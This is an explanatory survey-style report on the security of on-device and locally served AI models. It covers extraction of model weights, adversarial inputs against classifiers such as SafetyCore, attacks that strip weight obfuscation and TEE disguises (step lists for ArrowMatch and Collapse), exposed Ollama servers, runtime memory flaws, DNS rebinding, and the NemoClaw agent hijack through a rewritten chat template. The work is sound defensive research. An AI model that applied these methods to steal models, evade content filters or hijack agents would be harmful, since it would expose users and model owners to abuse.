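A company that copies a model avoids paying for a licence or for training its own. Sun and colleagues report that Face++, a supplier of face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline. A supplier of offline models can't easily count the devices that run them, so it may never notice an unpaid copy.

The researchers found 60 cases in which different companies used the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. Some of these may have been legitimate arrangements between related firms. But developers often shipped the licence file unprotected inside the app, so anyone who copied the model could take the licence too.

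Copying one supplier's model can also affect many apps. Sun and colleagues found the same liveness detection model, which checks that a living person and not a photo is in front of the camera, in 81 of the apps they studied. Someone who extracts it from the least protected app can use it to look for weaknesses in all the others.

### How gradients guide an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model err. A copy of the model makes such inputs much easier to find. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone, calculates how each part of the input affects the loss, and adjusts the input to increase it. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step:

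*x′* = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇*ₓL*)

Here *x* is the original image and *L* is the loss for the correct answer. The gradient ∇*ₓL* lists how quickly the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and *ε* sets how far each pixel value moves.

Suppose a tiny classifier multiplies four pixel values between 0 and 1 by the weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, and flags the image if the total is above 0. An image with the values 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 gets a total of 0.30 − 0.06 + 0.10 − 0.16 = 0.18, so the classifier correctly flags it. The loss rises as this total falls, so the attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Changing each pixel by *ε* = 0.15 gives the values 0.45, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.55. The total falls to −0.03, and the classifier no longer flags the image.

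A change of 0.15 would be easy to see, but a real image has many more values to alter. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528. If each had a weight of only 0.001 or −0.001, changing every value by 0.01 could shift the total by about 1.5, because all the changes push it in the same direction. Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, so attackers often use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

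### Getting gradients from a phone model

Phone runtimes generally run models without calculating gradients. Attackers first worked around this by using a surrogate, a similar model that does provide gradients. They craft an adversarial example for the surrogate and hope it also fools the target.

Many developers adapt a public model to their own task, a practice called transfer learning, and Smart App Attack exploits this. The attacker identifies the public model from the app's copy, uses it to build a surrogate similar to the app's model, and crafts the altered inputs on that surrogate. Huang and colleagues report that this worked on 38 of 53 real Android apps. All 53 used transfer learning, so the result doesn't apply to apps whose models aren't related to a public one.

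An attacker who can't get the weights can train a surrogate model on the target's outputs. Ren and colleagues did this with an app that detects whether a face is smiling, which they could query without limit. About 11% of their adversarial examples fooled the original model when they trained the surrogate on 3,000 images, and about 42% did when they used 24,000.

Converting the copied model itself works much better. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024), Zhou, Gao and colleagues collected 244 TensorFlow Lite models from Android apps and tried to turn them into PyTorch models, which can provide gradients. Existing tools converted only 16, mainly because the models used operations and number types designed for phones that had no direct equivalent in PyTorch. The researchers' own tool, REOM, converted 92.6% of the models by removing or translating these parts. Most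 of the converted models gave almost the same answers as the originals.

Attacks that used gradients from the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for earlier methods that used surrogates. Their alterations were a hundred times smaller. Earlier studies therefore probably underestimated how vulnerable these models were to someone who had copied them.

Quantisation does not prevent the conversion, because an attacker can use the scale factors in the file to recover approximate full-precision weights.

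Huang and colleagues report that another tool, TIM, rebuilds models in a similar way and also recovers the app's code for preparing inputs and interpreting outputs. That code helps an attacker because an app may resize or recolour a picture before the model receives it, which can stop an alteration designed for the model alone from working.

### SafetyCore and the blurred pictures

SafetyCore is an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024. Google Messages uses it to blur pictures that may contain nudity and to warn the user. The warnings are on by default for supervised children and signed-in teenagers, according to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*. Google says all detection happens on the device and the feature doesn't send detected pictures to the company. On-device detection protects users' privacy, but it also puts the classifier on phones that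 attackers can buy.

Guyomard and colleagues at Skyld AI found the model unencrypted among the service's downloaded files. They converted it with REOM and tested it with explicit and ordinary pictures to learn what its four output values meant. Explicit pictures pushed some of the values above 0.5. The researchers then used projected gradient descent to alter three harmless pictures so that the model would classify them as explicit. When they sent the pictures to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred all three.

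The more harmful attack would make the model miss an explicit picture, so that a child received it without a warning. Guyomard and colleagues say the same method can do this, but for ethical reasons they did not show an example. That is plausible, since the attacker only has to push the model's output the other way. However, they also claim that an attacker could fully bypass the filter with any picture, which goes well beyond their evidence. They demonstrated the attack on three harmless pictures and give no success rate.

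The attack also has practical limits. The researchers saved their altered pictures in a lossless format because JPEG compression would have removed some of the alteration. An altered picture may also stop working when Google updates the model. The researchers also tried to reconstruct typical training pictures through model inversion, but this failed, probably because the pictures in each category were too varied.

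### A message filter that its senders can fool

Apple's filter for text messages gives a sender a similar opportunity. One of its models sorts messages into promotions and transactions, such as delivery notices. Agyemang and colleagues tested the Indian English version by inserting zero-width characters, which a reader wouldn't see, between the letters of 20 messages. The model had classified all 20 correctly before the change, but only 7 afterwards.

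This attack needed no gradients, and a sender could attempt it without a copy of the model. The copy let the researchers test many alterations without sending any messages. The total of 13 errors includes mistakes in either direction, but a real spammer would benefit only when a promotion passed as a transaction. The researchers measured the model's labels, not where the Messages app finally put each text.

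Some scammers may not need an adversarial example. The filter's models labelled 8 or 9 of 10 unaltered phishing messages as transactions, apparently because Apple had designed them to detect advertising, not fraud.

### Who controls the input?

Huang and colleagues object to input-level attacks on the grounds that a phone's user normally decides what the model sees. This objection still applies after an attacker has copied the model. In studies such as REOM, the researchers gave altered images directly to the model, so the high success rates do not measure whether an attacker could get such an image into a victim's app.

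The objection is much weaker when the attacker normally supplies the input. SafetyCore and Apple's message filter both classify material that strangers send, so an attacker only has to send it. These cases are better evidence of practical risk than the attack rates on app classifiers, though they involve only a few examples and neither study reports an attack on real users.

Identity checks are another exception, since a fraudster can use the lender's app on their own phone. Sun and colleagues found more than 100 banking and loan apps that used local models and warned that copies could help people get past face checks. But if the lender's server accepts whatever result the app reports, a fraudster who controls the phone may find it easier to bypass the model by altering the app to report a pass. An adversarial example is more useful if the lender also checks the picture on its own server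 with the same or a similar model.

### Why copying matters less for open-weight models

Open weights are already public, so an attacker gains almost nothing by copying them from someone's laptop unless the owner has tuned them on private data. Using a public model against its licence may still break the law, but doing so doesn't require access to someone else's device.

Attackers can still make adversarial examples for open-weight models. They don't need to extract or convert the model first, because standard software can calculate gradients from the published weights. As with SafetyCore, the remaining obstacle is getting the altered input to the victim's model, which is easier if that model reads email or web pages.

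## Can encryption, obfuscation or secure hardware keep a model secret on someone else's device?

To answer a request, a device must at some point hold the model's weights, or numbers that work equally well, in a form its processor can use. An attacker who owns the device can wait for that point. Protections for proprietary models therefore either make the usable form hard to recognise or keep it in a part of the device that the owner can't read. Homomorphic encryption would avoid the problem by letting the device calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes it as often too slow for language models that must respond quickly.

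Even perfect protection would not stop an attacker from training a surrogate on the model's answers, just as they could with a model in a provider's data centre. Researchers therefore compare a surrogate trained only on a small number of answers with one built with help from whatever the device exposes. If the second is no better than the first, the protection has done as much as it can.

### Encrypted files

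Encryption keeps a model secret from someone who unpacks an app or copies its files but never runs it. Decryption is fast: *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that decrypting 8 gigabytes of weights took 0.9 seconds on a small Arm computer. But encryption does not prevent the kind of memory capture that Sun and colleagues carried out, because the running app has to decrypt the model. It works better against a thief who has only the disk, provided that the key is not on it.

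### Obfuscation

Obfuscation leaves the model working but makes it hard to understand. The tool ModelObfuscator replaces the names of a model's operations with random strings, moves the weights out of the model file into program code, and adds fake layers that don't change the output. This defeats software that reads standard model files. According to Huang and colleagues, it slows the model by about 1%, but uses about 20% more memory and adds 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes to the app.

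Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *DynaMO* how to undo this obfuscation while the model runs. The runtime still has to find the right code for each operation, even if the operation has a meaningless name. The researchers inserted their own code at that point to record the weights as they arrived. To find the fake layers, they made each layer copy its input to its output and judged it fake if the model's answer stayed the same. Across ten models, they recovered 98.76% of the weights and correctly told real layers from fake ones 99.89% of the time. Each model took 5 to 20 minutes.

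Their own defence, DynaMO, keeps some weights disguised even during the calculation. Suppose two layers multiply a value by 0.5 and then by 0.4. DynaMO can halve the first weight to 0.25 and double the second to 0.8. The combined effect is still to multiply by 0.2, but an attacker who records either weight gets the wrong number. Because the correction is part of a later layer's weights, the attacker has no separate step to find. The fake layers can also carry part of the correction, so replacing one with a copying step now changes the answer.

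Huang and colleagues report that with DynaMO, the share of weights extracted fell from 98.76% to 52.52%, while memory use rose by 28.1%. That figure may overstate the protection, because the test counted a weight as extracted only if it matched the original, and the disguised weights together give the same answers as the originals. An attacker who copied all of them, along with the order of the layers, would have a working model without knowing the original weights. Obfuscation should also do little against the DeMistify attack, which leaves the model inside the app and sends it new inputs.

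### Tying a model to its app

A maker can also design a model to work only inside the app it came with. *MMGuard* (Hua, Li and Wang, 2021) describes a method in which the app and the model check each other. The model needs a key that the app derives from its own signature, and gives useless answers without it. When the app starts, it calculates the model's hash and stops if the file has changed. The method is meant to stop a competitor from moving the model into another app and an attacker from swapping in an altered model.

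Huang and colleagues report that the tool added 449 milliseconds on average to the time the model takes to start, an increase of 50 to 69%. It worked automatically on 37 of the 43 apps tested. But the app creates the key and checks the hash on the attacker's own phone, where the attacker can watch or alter the app. Someone who rebuilds the app to include a harmful model could also remove the check, so it protects users only if the rest of their app is genuine.

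### Running the whole model in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps the usable weights where the main operating system can't read them. Many phones have a TEE called TrustZone, which divides the device into a normal side, where Android and its apps run, and a secure side with a very small operating system. Even an owner with full control of Android can't read the secure side's memory through software.

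TrustZone software usually handles much smaller jobs than running a language model. Wang, Shi and colleagues first tried simply running Llama 3 8B inside TrustZone, where the model takes up 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. Preparing the secure side, loading the weights and decrypting them delayed the first token by 11.6 seconds. Up to 4.2 seconds of that went to clearing a large enough unbroken stretch of memory. The secure side also couldn't use the neural processor, so the main processor needed 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt.

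The TZ-LLM system makes two main changes. A model always uses its weights in the same order, so TZ-LLM loads and decrypts the next ones while the processor is working with the current ones. It also lets the secure side temporarily use the neural processor. TZ-LLM leaves that chip's full control software, about 60,000 lines, on the normal side and adds only about 1,000 lines to the secure side to start protected jobs. Putting all the control software on the secure side would create many more places for a bug to expose the weights.

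Wang and colleagues found that TZ-LLM took 5.2 to 28.3% longer than an unprotected version to produce the first token and generated later tokens 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly. The unprotected version also loaded its weights as it ran, so a program that kept its model in memory would probably start sooner than either. Still, the result shows that full protection no longer has to make a phone model unusably slow.

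But an app developer can't easily adopt such a system. TZ-LLM is a prototype that changes the phone's secure software, and Huang and colleagues note that phones still lack a widely adopted way to support different models, runtimes and chips inside a TEE. *ASGARD* instead uses virtualisation, which divides one computer into several isolated ones, to protect both the model and the accelerator that runs it. The system works with existing Arm chips, and the paper reports almost no loss of speed.

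On a PC, an older type of TEE may have no access to the graphics processor. In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) ran a four-layer version of Llama 2 and got 17.4 tokens a second on the graphics processor, but only 1.8 inside Intel's SGX, a TEE on the main processor. When they split the work between the two, they got 8.4. Nvidia and others now sell hardware that extends protection to graphics processors, but it is not yet widely available.

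### Splitting the work with a faster chip

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying inputs *X* by large tables of weights *W*. In a split design, the TEE keeps the lighter operations and sends these multiplications to the graphics processor, which the attacker can read. Some early designs sent the less sensitive weights without disguising them, but later work found that this revealed too much. Newer designs disguise the weights first. The graphics processor multiplies *X* by the disguised table, and the TEE removes the disguise from the result. The TEE also masks the inputs it sends out.

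Removing the disguise has to take much less work than the multiplication, or there would be no point in sending the multiplication out. Several designs therefore rely on reordering the table's columns and multiplying each column by a secret number, both of which take little computation.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) broke this kind of protection with an attack called ArrowMatch. Think of a column of numbers as an arrow. Moving the column within the table leaves the arrow unchanged, and multiplying it by a positive number changes only the arrow's length, not its direction. Most makers start from a public model and fine-tune it, which barely turns the arrows. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle, the average distance between a fine-tuned column and its public original was 0.0006, while the distance to the next-closest public column was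 0.80.

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker identifies the public model that the maker started from and downloads it.
2. For each disguised column, the attacker finds the public column that points in the most similar direction. This reveals the column's original position.
3. The attacker stretches or shrinks the disguised column to the length of its public match.
4. The attacker collects answers from the protected model, equal to less than 1% of its training data, and uses them to correct the remaining errors.

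Suppose two columns of a public model are (3, 4) and (5, −1), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4.0) and (5.0, −0.9). The TEE halves the first, doubles the second and swaps them, so the attacker sees (10.0, −1.8) and (1.55, 2.0). The column (10.0, −1.8) points in almost the same direction as the public column (5, −1), so the attacker can match the two. Shrinking it to the length of (5, −1) gives about (5.02, −0.90), very close to the secret column (5.0, −0.9).

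The ArrowMatch attack put more than 99% of columns back in the right place. In one test, on a model that sorted images into 100 categories, surrogates built with ArrowMatch were right 87 to 90% of the time across all five protections tested. A surrogate trained without the weights was right 44% of the time, and one built from the unprotected weights 93%. The attack needs the public model that the protected one was built from, so in this form it does not work on a model trained entirely from scratch.

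### ArrowCloak, and how it failed

Wang, Dong and colleagues also designed a defence, ArrowCloak, that turns the arrows. It adds a multiple of one secret column *v* to every column *wᵢ*:

*w̃ᵢ* = *pᵢwᵢ* + *qᵢv*

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are secret numbers. In the example, if *v* is (4, −9) and both numbers are 1, the column (3.1, 4.0) becomes (7.1, −5.0). That points much more nearly along (5, −1) than along (3, 4), so the attacker picks the wrong match.

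The graphics processor returns *Xw̃ᵢ*, which equals *pᵢXwᵢ* + *qᵢXv*. The TEE calculates *Xv* once, then recovers *Xwᵢ* for each column by subtracting *qᵢXv* and dividing by *pᵢ*. This takes little computation because the TEE multiplies *X* by one column instead of the 768 or more in a typical table.

Against ArrowCloak, the surrogates were on average 1.10 times as accurate as those trained without the weights, compared with 1.65 times for the best earlier protection in each test. GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak, 4.3 seconds when split without disguise, and 23.3 seconds when run entirely inside SGX. ArrowCloak's designers also argued that recovering the weights was related to a well-known hard problem in cryptography.

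*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that breaks ArrowCloak. It shows that seven published protections, including ArrowCloak, use only four kinds of operation: reordering columns, scaling columns, altering a small number of individual weights, and adding a mask that pushes every column in the same few directions. ArrowCloak's mask uses a single direction out of 768 or more, so most of the information in each column is still available to an attacker who can find that direction.

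Their attack, Collapse, finds it by comparing several disguised versions of the same weights. Many of these designs change their secret numbers regularly to make attacks harder, but every change gives the attacker another version to compare. Collapse first matches columns across versions by counting how many independent directions a group of columns covers. Columns with the same original cover fewer than unrelated ones. With four matched versions, the attacker can identify the directions the masks added and subtract them. Much as in ArrowMatch, the attacker then compares the result with the public model to restore the columns' order and lengths, and trains briefly on a small amount of data.

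Across ten combinations of model and task, the surrogates that Collapse produced from weights protected by ArrowCloak averaged 90.3% accuracy. Surrogates built from the unprotected weights averaged 91.1%, and those trained without the weights averaged 62.5%. Results for the other protections were almost the same. One of these, *LoRO* (2025), had reported an average response time 1.49 times the normal one, compared with 112 times for running everything in a TEE. Zhou and colleagues tested how each design disguises its weights, not the complete systems, and ran each combination once. All the tasks involved classifying text or images, so it is less clear how well a stolen copy would generate text.

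Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes both columns and rows. It took about as long as ArrowCloak and brought the average down to 62.2%, no better than an attacker would do without the weights. But they tested it only against the original form of Collapse, and ArrowCloak had also looked strong against the attack its designers had in mind. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their disguise would withstand an attack designed for it.

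Another approach is to put only the private weights in the TEE and leave the public ones outside it. TEESlice does this by training the private part as small, separate pieces, but the model's maker has to plan for it before training. When the private part is a set of adapters, *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping all of them in the TEE causes long delays as data moves back and forth, so it protects only the adapters that would help a thief most.

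### What the TEE designs leave out

These results all assume that the attacker can't read the TEE itself. TZ-LLM excludes several ways of doing so:

- **Physical attacks on memory.** TrustZone blocks software from reading protected memory but does not encrypt what is stored there. An attacker with the right equipment may be able to read the memory chips directly.
- **Side channels.** The timing or power use of the protected computation may reveal something about the model.
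- **Attacks on the cryptography.** The design assumes that the encryption of the model file holds.
- **Denial of service.** The normal side can stop the model from running, although this does not reveal the weights.

The other designs make similar exceptions. Zhou and colleagues exclude side channels and also transient-execution attacks, which exploit work that a processor starts in advance and then discards. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have used side channels against models in TEEs, but leave such attacks to other defences. Nayan and colleagues assume an attacker with only ordinary user access, which is much less than a determined phone owner can get.

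The exclusions matter because the most likely thief of a proprietary model is someone who owns the device and can open it up. Some designs cover part of this gap. GuardiaNN, which Huang and colleagues include in their survey, keeps weights encrypted in main memory and decrypts them only in a small memory inside the chip, where they are harder to reach. But every design relies on the software in its TEE being secure. In TZ-LLM that includes the program that runs the model, so a serious bug in it could expose the weights.

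### Watermarks

A watermark can help a model's maker prove that a copy is stolen, but it does not prevent copying. The maker adjusts some weights so that the model gives unusual answers to a few secret test inputs. If a competitor's model gives the same unusual answers, it is probably a copy. The maker can check this by querying the suspect model, without seeing its weights.

THEMIS, a tool in Huang and colleagues' survey, can add a watermark to a finished phone model without the original training data. It succeeded with 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. When the tool had no labelled data, the watermark could lower the model's accuracy by up to 12.76%, which many makers would find unacceptable. A thief may also be able to remove the evidence by converting the model to another format or by having the app change its answers slightly. And the maker has to find the stolen copy first, which is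 hard if it runs only on other people's devices.

*AttestLLM* (2025) uses a watermark for a different purpose, to detect when someone has replaced the approved model on a device with another. It puts the mark in the intermediate values that the language model computes, and a program in the TEE checks for it while the model runs.

### Defences for one problem, attacks on several

Nearly all of these protections are meant to stop theft, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no papers on defences against adversarial inputs. Every type of defence in the survey by Huang and colleagues is meant to limit theft. The survey lists only one tool, MMGuard, as a defence against backdoors and altered weights, and it lists no defence against attacks that waste a device's energy.

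Hiding a model's weights gives some protection against adversarial inputs, because an attacker without the weights can't calculate exact gradients. Huang and colleagues say some obfuscation tools provide this protection. But the model still makes the same mistakes, and an attacker can look for them with a surrogate model or by trial and error.

The count of zero probably overstates the gap in practice, because Tsiatsikas and colleagues looked only for work on models that run on devices. Makers can also use general methods such as adversarial training, which happens before the model reaches any device and teaches it to classify altered inputs correctly. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an earlier survey that describes adversarial training as practical even for tiny models that run on microcontrollers.

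## How do attackers reach a local model through the program that serves it?

For someone running an open-weight model, theft of the weights is less of a threat than strangers using the model, reading the owner's data or changing how the model behaves. Strangers can reach the model through the runtime, because many runtimes are also servers that answer requests from other programs, such as a chat window or a code editor. If the owner exposes the server too widely, it also accepts requests from other people's programs.

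### From one computer to the whole internet

A server listens for requests on a numbered port at one or more addresses. Ollama uses port 11434. The loopback address, 127.0.0.1, always refers to the computer itself, so a server that listens only there accepts requests only from programs on the same machine. A server set to 0.0.0.0 listens on every network connection the computer has.

Ollama listens by default on 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same computer can reach, according to its documentation. Any of those programs can use the model without a password. Owners often want to reach the model from a phone or a second computer as well, and can do so by changing one setting, OLLAMA_HOST. The desktop app also has a switch labelled "Expose Ollama to the network", according to a guide from ObjectGraph, a software developer. Ollama still doesn't ask for a password after either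 change.

Whether strangers can then connect depends on the network. A rented server usually has a public address that anyone can reach. A home computer is normally behind a router that drops unrequested connections from outside, so the change exposes it only to other devices on the home network. Strangers can still reach it if the owner has set the router to forward the port or if the computer has a publicly reachable IPv6 address.

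Docker, a tool that runs programs in isolated containers, can expose Ollama to outsiders even if the owner never changes Ollama's settings. Outsiders can't reach a port inside a container until the user publishes it. The example command in Ollama's instructions publishes port 11434 without specifying an address, so Docker opens the port on all the computer's network addresses. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* calls this "insecure by default". On a rented server, someone who copies the example may put an Ollama service without a password on the public internet.

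A firewall may not stop attackers from reaching a model served from a Docker container. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* warns that Docker is incompatible with ufw, Ubuntu's firewall tool. Docker sends traffic for published ports around ufw's rules, so a published port stays open even if the owner has told ufw to block it.

### Why the counts of exposed servers differ

Three organisations have published very different figures for the number of Ollama servers on the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 in 130 countries. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the security company Cyera estimated about 300,000 in May 2026. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 in a scan on 10 November 2026.

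Much of the difference between the two scans comes from their length. SentinelLABS and Censys counted every host they saw over 293 days, including the 36% they saw only once. They made 7.23 million observations, so on an average day they can't have recorded more than about 24,700 different hosts. They put the persistent core at 23,000. The total of 175,108 probably also counts some computers several times, because many internet providers change their customers' addresses.

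That still leaves about three times as many hosts as Rapid7 found. A fall in exposure is unlikely to explain the difference, since *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reported in July 2026 that exposed AI tools of all kinds had increased by more than 60% in nine months. The two scans may have used different tests for what counts as an open Ollama server. Scans can also include decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Rapid7's figure is the most direct evidence of how many servers were open at one moment. Cyera's estimate looks high compared with both scans.

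The SentinelLABS study gives two figures for the share of hosts on residential networks, 56% and 32%, but neither is a count of homes. The 56%, which is especially easy to misread that way, is the share of hosts on networks run by fixed-line telecom companies. These include home internet providers, but they may also connect offices and host servers. The 32% comes from grouping the same hosts into broader kinds of infrastructure, and it combines telecom and residential networks. The largest cloud providers also accounted for 32%. The researchers could not classify 19% of hosts by the first method or 16% by the second.

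Residential hosts also tended to store more models but were less often running one when scanned. This is consistent with people switching their home computers on and off, and it makes those computers less useful to an intruder than a rented server that is always on.

### What outsiders left behind

An open Ollama server lets anyone list, run and delete its models, download new ones to it, or create altered copies. New models appear in the list, so it can show that a stranger has used the server. Rapid7 read these lists and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%), according to a German article on the scan, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). The table gives the main signs, and some servers had more than one.

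| Sign in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Markers such as "zzvitals-beacon", some of which include the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models downloaded from a bare numerical address | 1,817 |
| Models downloaded through free tunnels or throwaway storage sites | 1,721 |
| Models named after GPT-4o, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, probably small models under new names | 1,190 |
| Encoded paths to files, including a system password file | 55 |

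When a server downloads a model from a stranger's address, the stranger learns that the server accepts outside commands and can make outbound connections, even if nobody ever runs the model. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the servers' owners had apparently not noticed them for five months.

The signs vary in strength. An owner might name a small local model "gpt-4o" so that a program written for OpenAI's service will accept it. Some of the markers may come from people who only map open servers. The 55 file paths show that attackers wanted passwords, cloud settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key, but not that they got them. The method resembles Probllama, an attack on a flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 doesn't know which versions these servers ran. A clean list doesn't prove that a server is safe, because an intruder can delete entries.

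Strangers find open servers quickly. In late October 2026, the fraud-detection company Vectoral put 14 decoys online that imitated Ollama and two similar programs. The decoys received their first malicious request within five hours and 426,832 requests over four weeks (Lenhard, 2026, *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*). About three quarters of the requests only gathered information, such as which models were installed, and only about 6% of the 11,312 addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything.

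SentinelLABS rates tool use on open servers without proper logins as the most serious risk, because a model with tools can carry out actions as well as write text. More than 48% of the hosts it observed advertised support for tools. That label means the model can write a request to use a tool, but it doesn't show that the owner has connected any. With Ollama, the program that sent the prompt normally has to carry out the request, so a stranger who prompts the model directly would have to run the tool themselves. The danger is greater when the open service is a complete agent or a system that searches the owner's documents. Rapid7 found models used for document search on 28% of the servers and suspects that many are connected to internal files.

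Open servers can also cost their owners money. On 79% of them, the list included at least one cloud model, which runs on Ollama's own computers. If the owner has signed in, a stranger could use the owner's account through the open port. Rapid7 did not send prompts to the models, so it doesn't know how many servers were signed in.

Rapid7 advises owners to treat a server with an unexplained model as compromised. Cornelißen suggests disconnecting it, saving the logs and the model list before deleting anything, replacing every password and key stored on it, and then reinstalling the server. Deleting the unexplained model isn't enough, because the intruder may have changed something else.

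### A file that is larger on paper

A stranger can use an open port to call the functions that the runtime offers to everyone. A flaw in the runtime can also expose data that it was not meant to share. Bleeding Llama, a flaw in Ollama that Cyera disclosed on 5 May 2026, lets an attacker obtain such data with a malformed GGUF file.

The runtime uses the file's tensor table to work out how much data to read. Suppose the table describes a one-megabyte block, but the file contains only one kilobyte of weights. Unless the loader compares the two sizes and rejects the file, it will read past the end of the weights into whatever lies next to them in memory, an error called an out-of-bounds read.

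On a server, the neighbouring memory may hold other people's conversations, system prompts and the keys to online services. NewMaxx reports that an attacker could extract this data with three requests and no password. The flaw, listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2026-7482, has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. The owner doesn't have to download anything, because the attacker supplies the file.

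Ollama had fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1 on 25 February, about ten weeks before Cyera disclosed it, but the fix protected only people who had installed the update. On macOS and Windows, Ollama downloads updates automatically and the user restarts the app to apply them. On Linux, which most rented servers run, the owner has to run the installer again to update.

The Windows updater also had flaws. An updater downloads and runs programs, so a flaw in how it accepts updates can let an attacker run their own program instead. On 10 May 2026, NewMaxx listed the Windows flaws as unpatched and advised users to turn off automatic updates. Users who did so had to install later security fixes by hand.

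### Memory used after the program has released it

Cyera's researchers also found ten flaws in llama.cpp, the runtime inside Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and many other programs. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes the three places they searched, where llama.cpp receives data or commands from outside: the code that reads model files, the server that handles network requests, and the library that runs a model for an Android app. Llama.cpp's programmers have to reserve and release memory by hand, which makes mistakes easy.

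Some of the ten flaws involve sizes, as in Bleeding Llama. One is an unchecked multiplication in the code that sets up a batch of input. Multiplying sizes can go wrong because a 32-bit variable can only hold whole numbers up to about 4.29 billion, and a larger result wraps round to a smaller one. For example, 65,536 × 65,537 is about 4.295 billion, but the variable would store it as 65,536. If the program uses that figure to reserve memory, it reserves far too little and then writes past the end.

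The two most severe flaws affect llama-server, the server that comes with llama.cpp. One of its options unloads the model after a period without requests to free memory. When a request arrives, one part of the program checks that the model is loaded and then starts reading the request. If the request is long, another part may treat the server as idle and free the model's memory while the first part is still reading. The first part then tries to read the model's vocabulary from the freed memory.

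This is a use-after-free flaw. It becomes dangerous when an attacker fills the released memory with their own data, because the program then treats that data as the vocabulary. Tokarev and Itach managed this in about one attempt in a hundred, and made the server read from an address they had chosen. They did not run their own code, which would have required finding where other things were in memory and building a convincing fake vocabulary. The flaws score 9.2 out of 10, but a remote attacker can use them only if the owner has turned on the idle option.

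The Android flaw follows the same pattern. Many apps copied a sample from the llama.cpp project that connects an app's screens to the model. If a user leaves the chat while the model is still working, one part of the app can release memory that another part is still using. Tokarev and Itach demonstrated an attack that used this flaw to run code with the app's permissions, which would allow an attacker to read its private files. They targeted a benchmarking function because it gave them the most time to act, and one of their two suggestions for finding the memory addresses the attack needs relies on code already inside the app. The attack would probably be much harder for a stranger targeting an ordinary chat app.

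When the researchers last checked, on 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched in llama.cpp, including both server flaws. The project replaced the Android sample in December 2025, but the new version still lacks a lock in its C++ code. Apps that copied the old sample keep the flaw until their developers replace that code. The researchers first reported a flaw in July 2025, and the project closed several of their reports without a fix. The researchers have since published their own patches for the five unpatched flaws. People who run llama-server can check its release notes for CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 to see whether their version fixes the two server flaws.

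### How a web page can reach the loopback address

Other computers can't connect directly to a server on the loopback address, but the owner's browser runs on the same computer and runs scripts from strangers' websites. Browsers normally stop a script from reading answers from any site other than its own, but they identify a site by its name and port, not by its numerical address. DNS is the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses, and the owner of a name controls its entry. An attack called DNS rebinding exploits the browser's reliance on names.

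The attack works as follows:

1. The victim opens a page on the attacker's site. The site's name leads to the attacker's server, which sends a page with a script in it.
2. The attacker changes the directory entry so that the same name leads to 127.0.0.1.
3. The script sends another request to the same name. The browser looks the name up again and delivers the request to the victim's own computer.
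4. The name and port haven't changed, so the browser lets the script read the answer.

The server can still detect the trick, because each web request includes a Host header containing the name the browser used to reach the server. In a genuine local request, that name is something like "localhost", but here it is the attacker's. *Technical Advisory* (Doussot, 2024) describes the attack, which NCC Group reported to Ollama. Ollama fixed it in version 0.1.29 by checking the header. But Ollama skips this check when it listens on anything other than the loopback address, presumably because people may then reach it under many different names. Its other check compares the name of the page with the name in the Host header, and these match because both are the attacker's.

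### The NemoClaw case

NemoClaw, a tool from the chip maker NVIDIA, made it possible for attackers to use this exception to take over an AI agent. It runs the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox to protect the rest of the computer, and can use Ollama to run the agent's model. A program in a Docker container can't normally reach the computer's loopback address, so NemoClaw started Ollama on 0.0.0.0, which switched off the model's protection. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) reports that NemoClaw told users Ollama was on "localhost:11434", which gave them no reason to think that anything else could connect.

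Once a malicious page can reach Ollama, it can do anything the service allows. Itach and Luz first considered adding a hidden system prompt to the model, but OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, which overrides the hidden one. They instead rewrote the chat template to add their text to every system prompt. The rewritten template works like the poisoned templates in downloaded files, except that the victim chose a clean model and the attacker changed it later.

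In the demonstration, the agent answered a simple question normally. After one visit to the malicious page, its answer to the same question included the researchers' marker. The change lasted through later conversations and affected every program that used the model. The sandbox could still protect files on the computer, but not code repositories or online services that the owner had allowed the agent to use.

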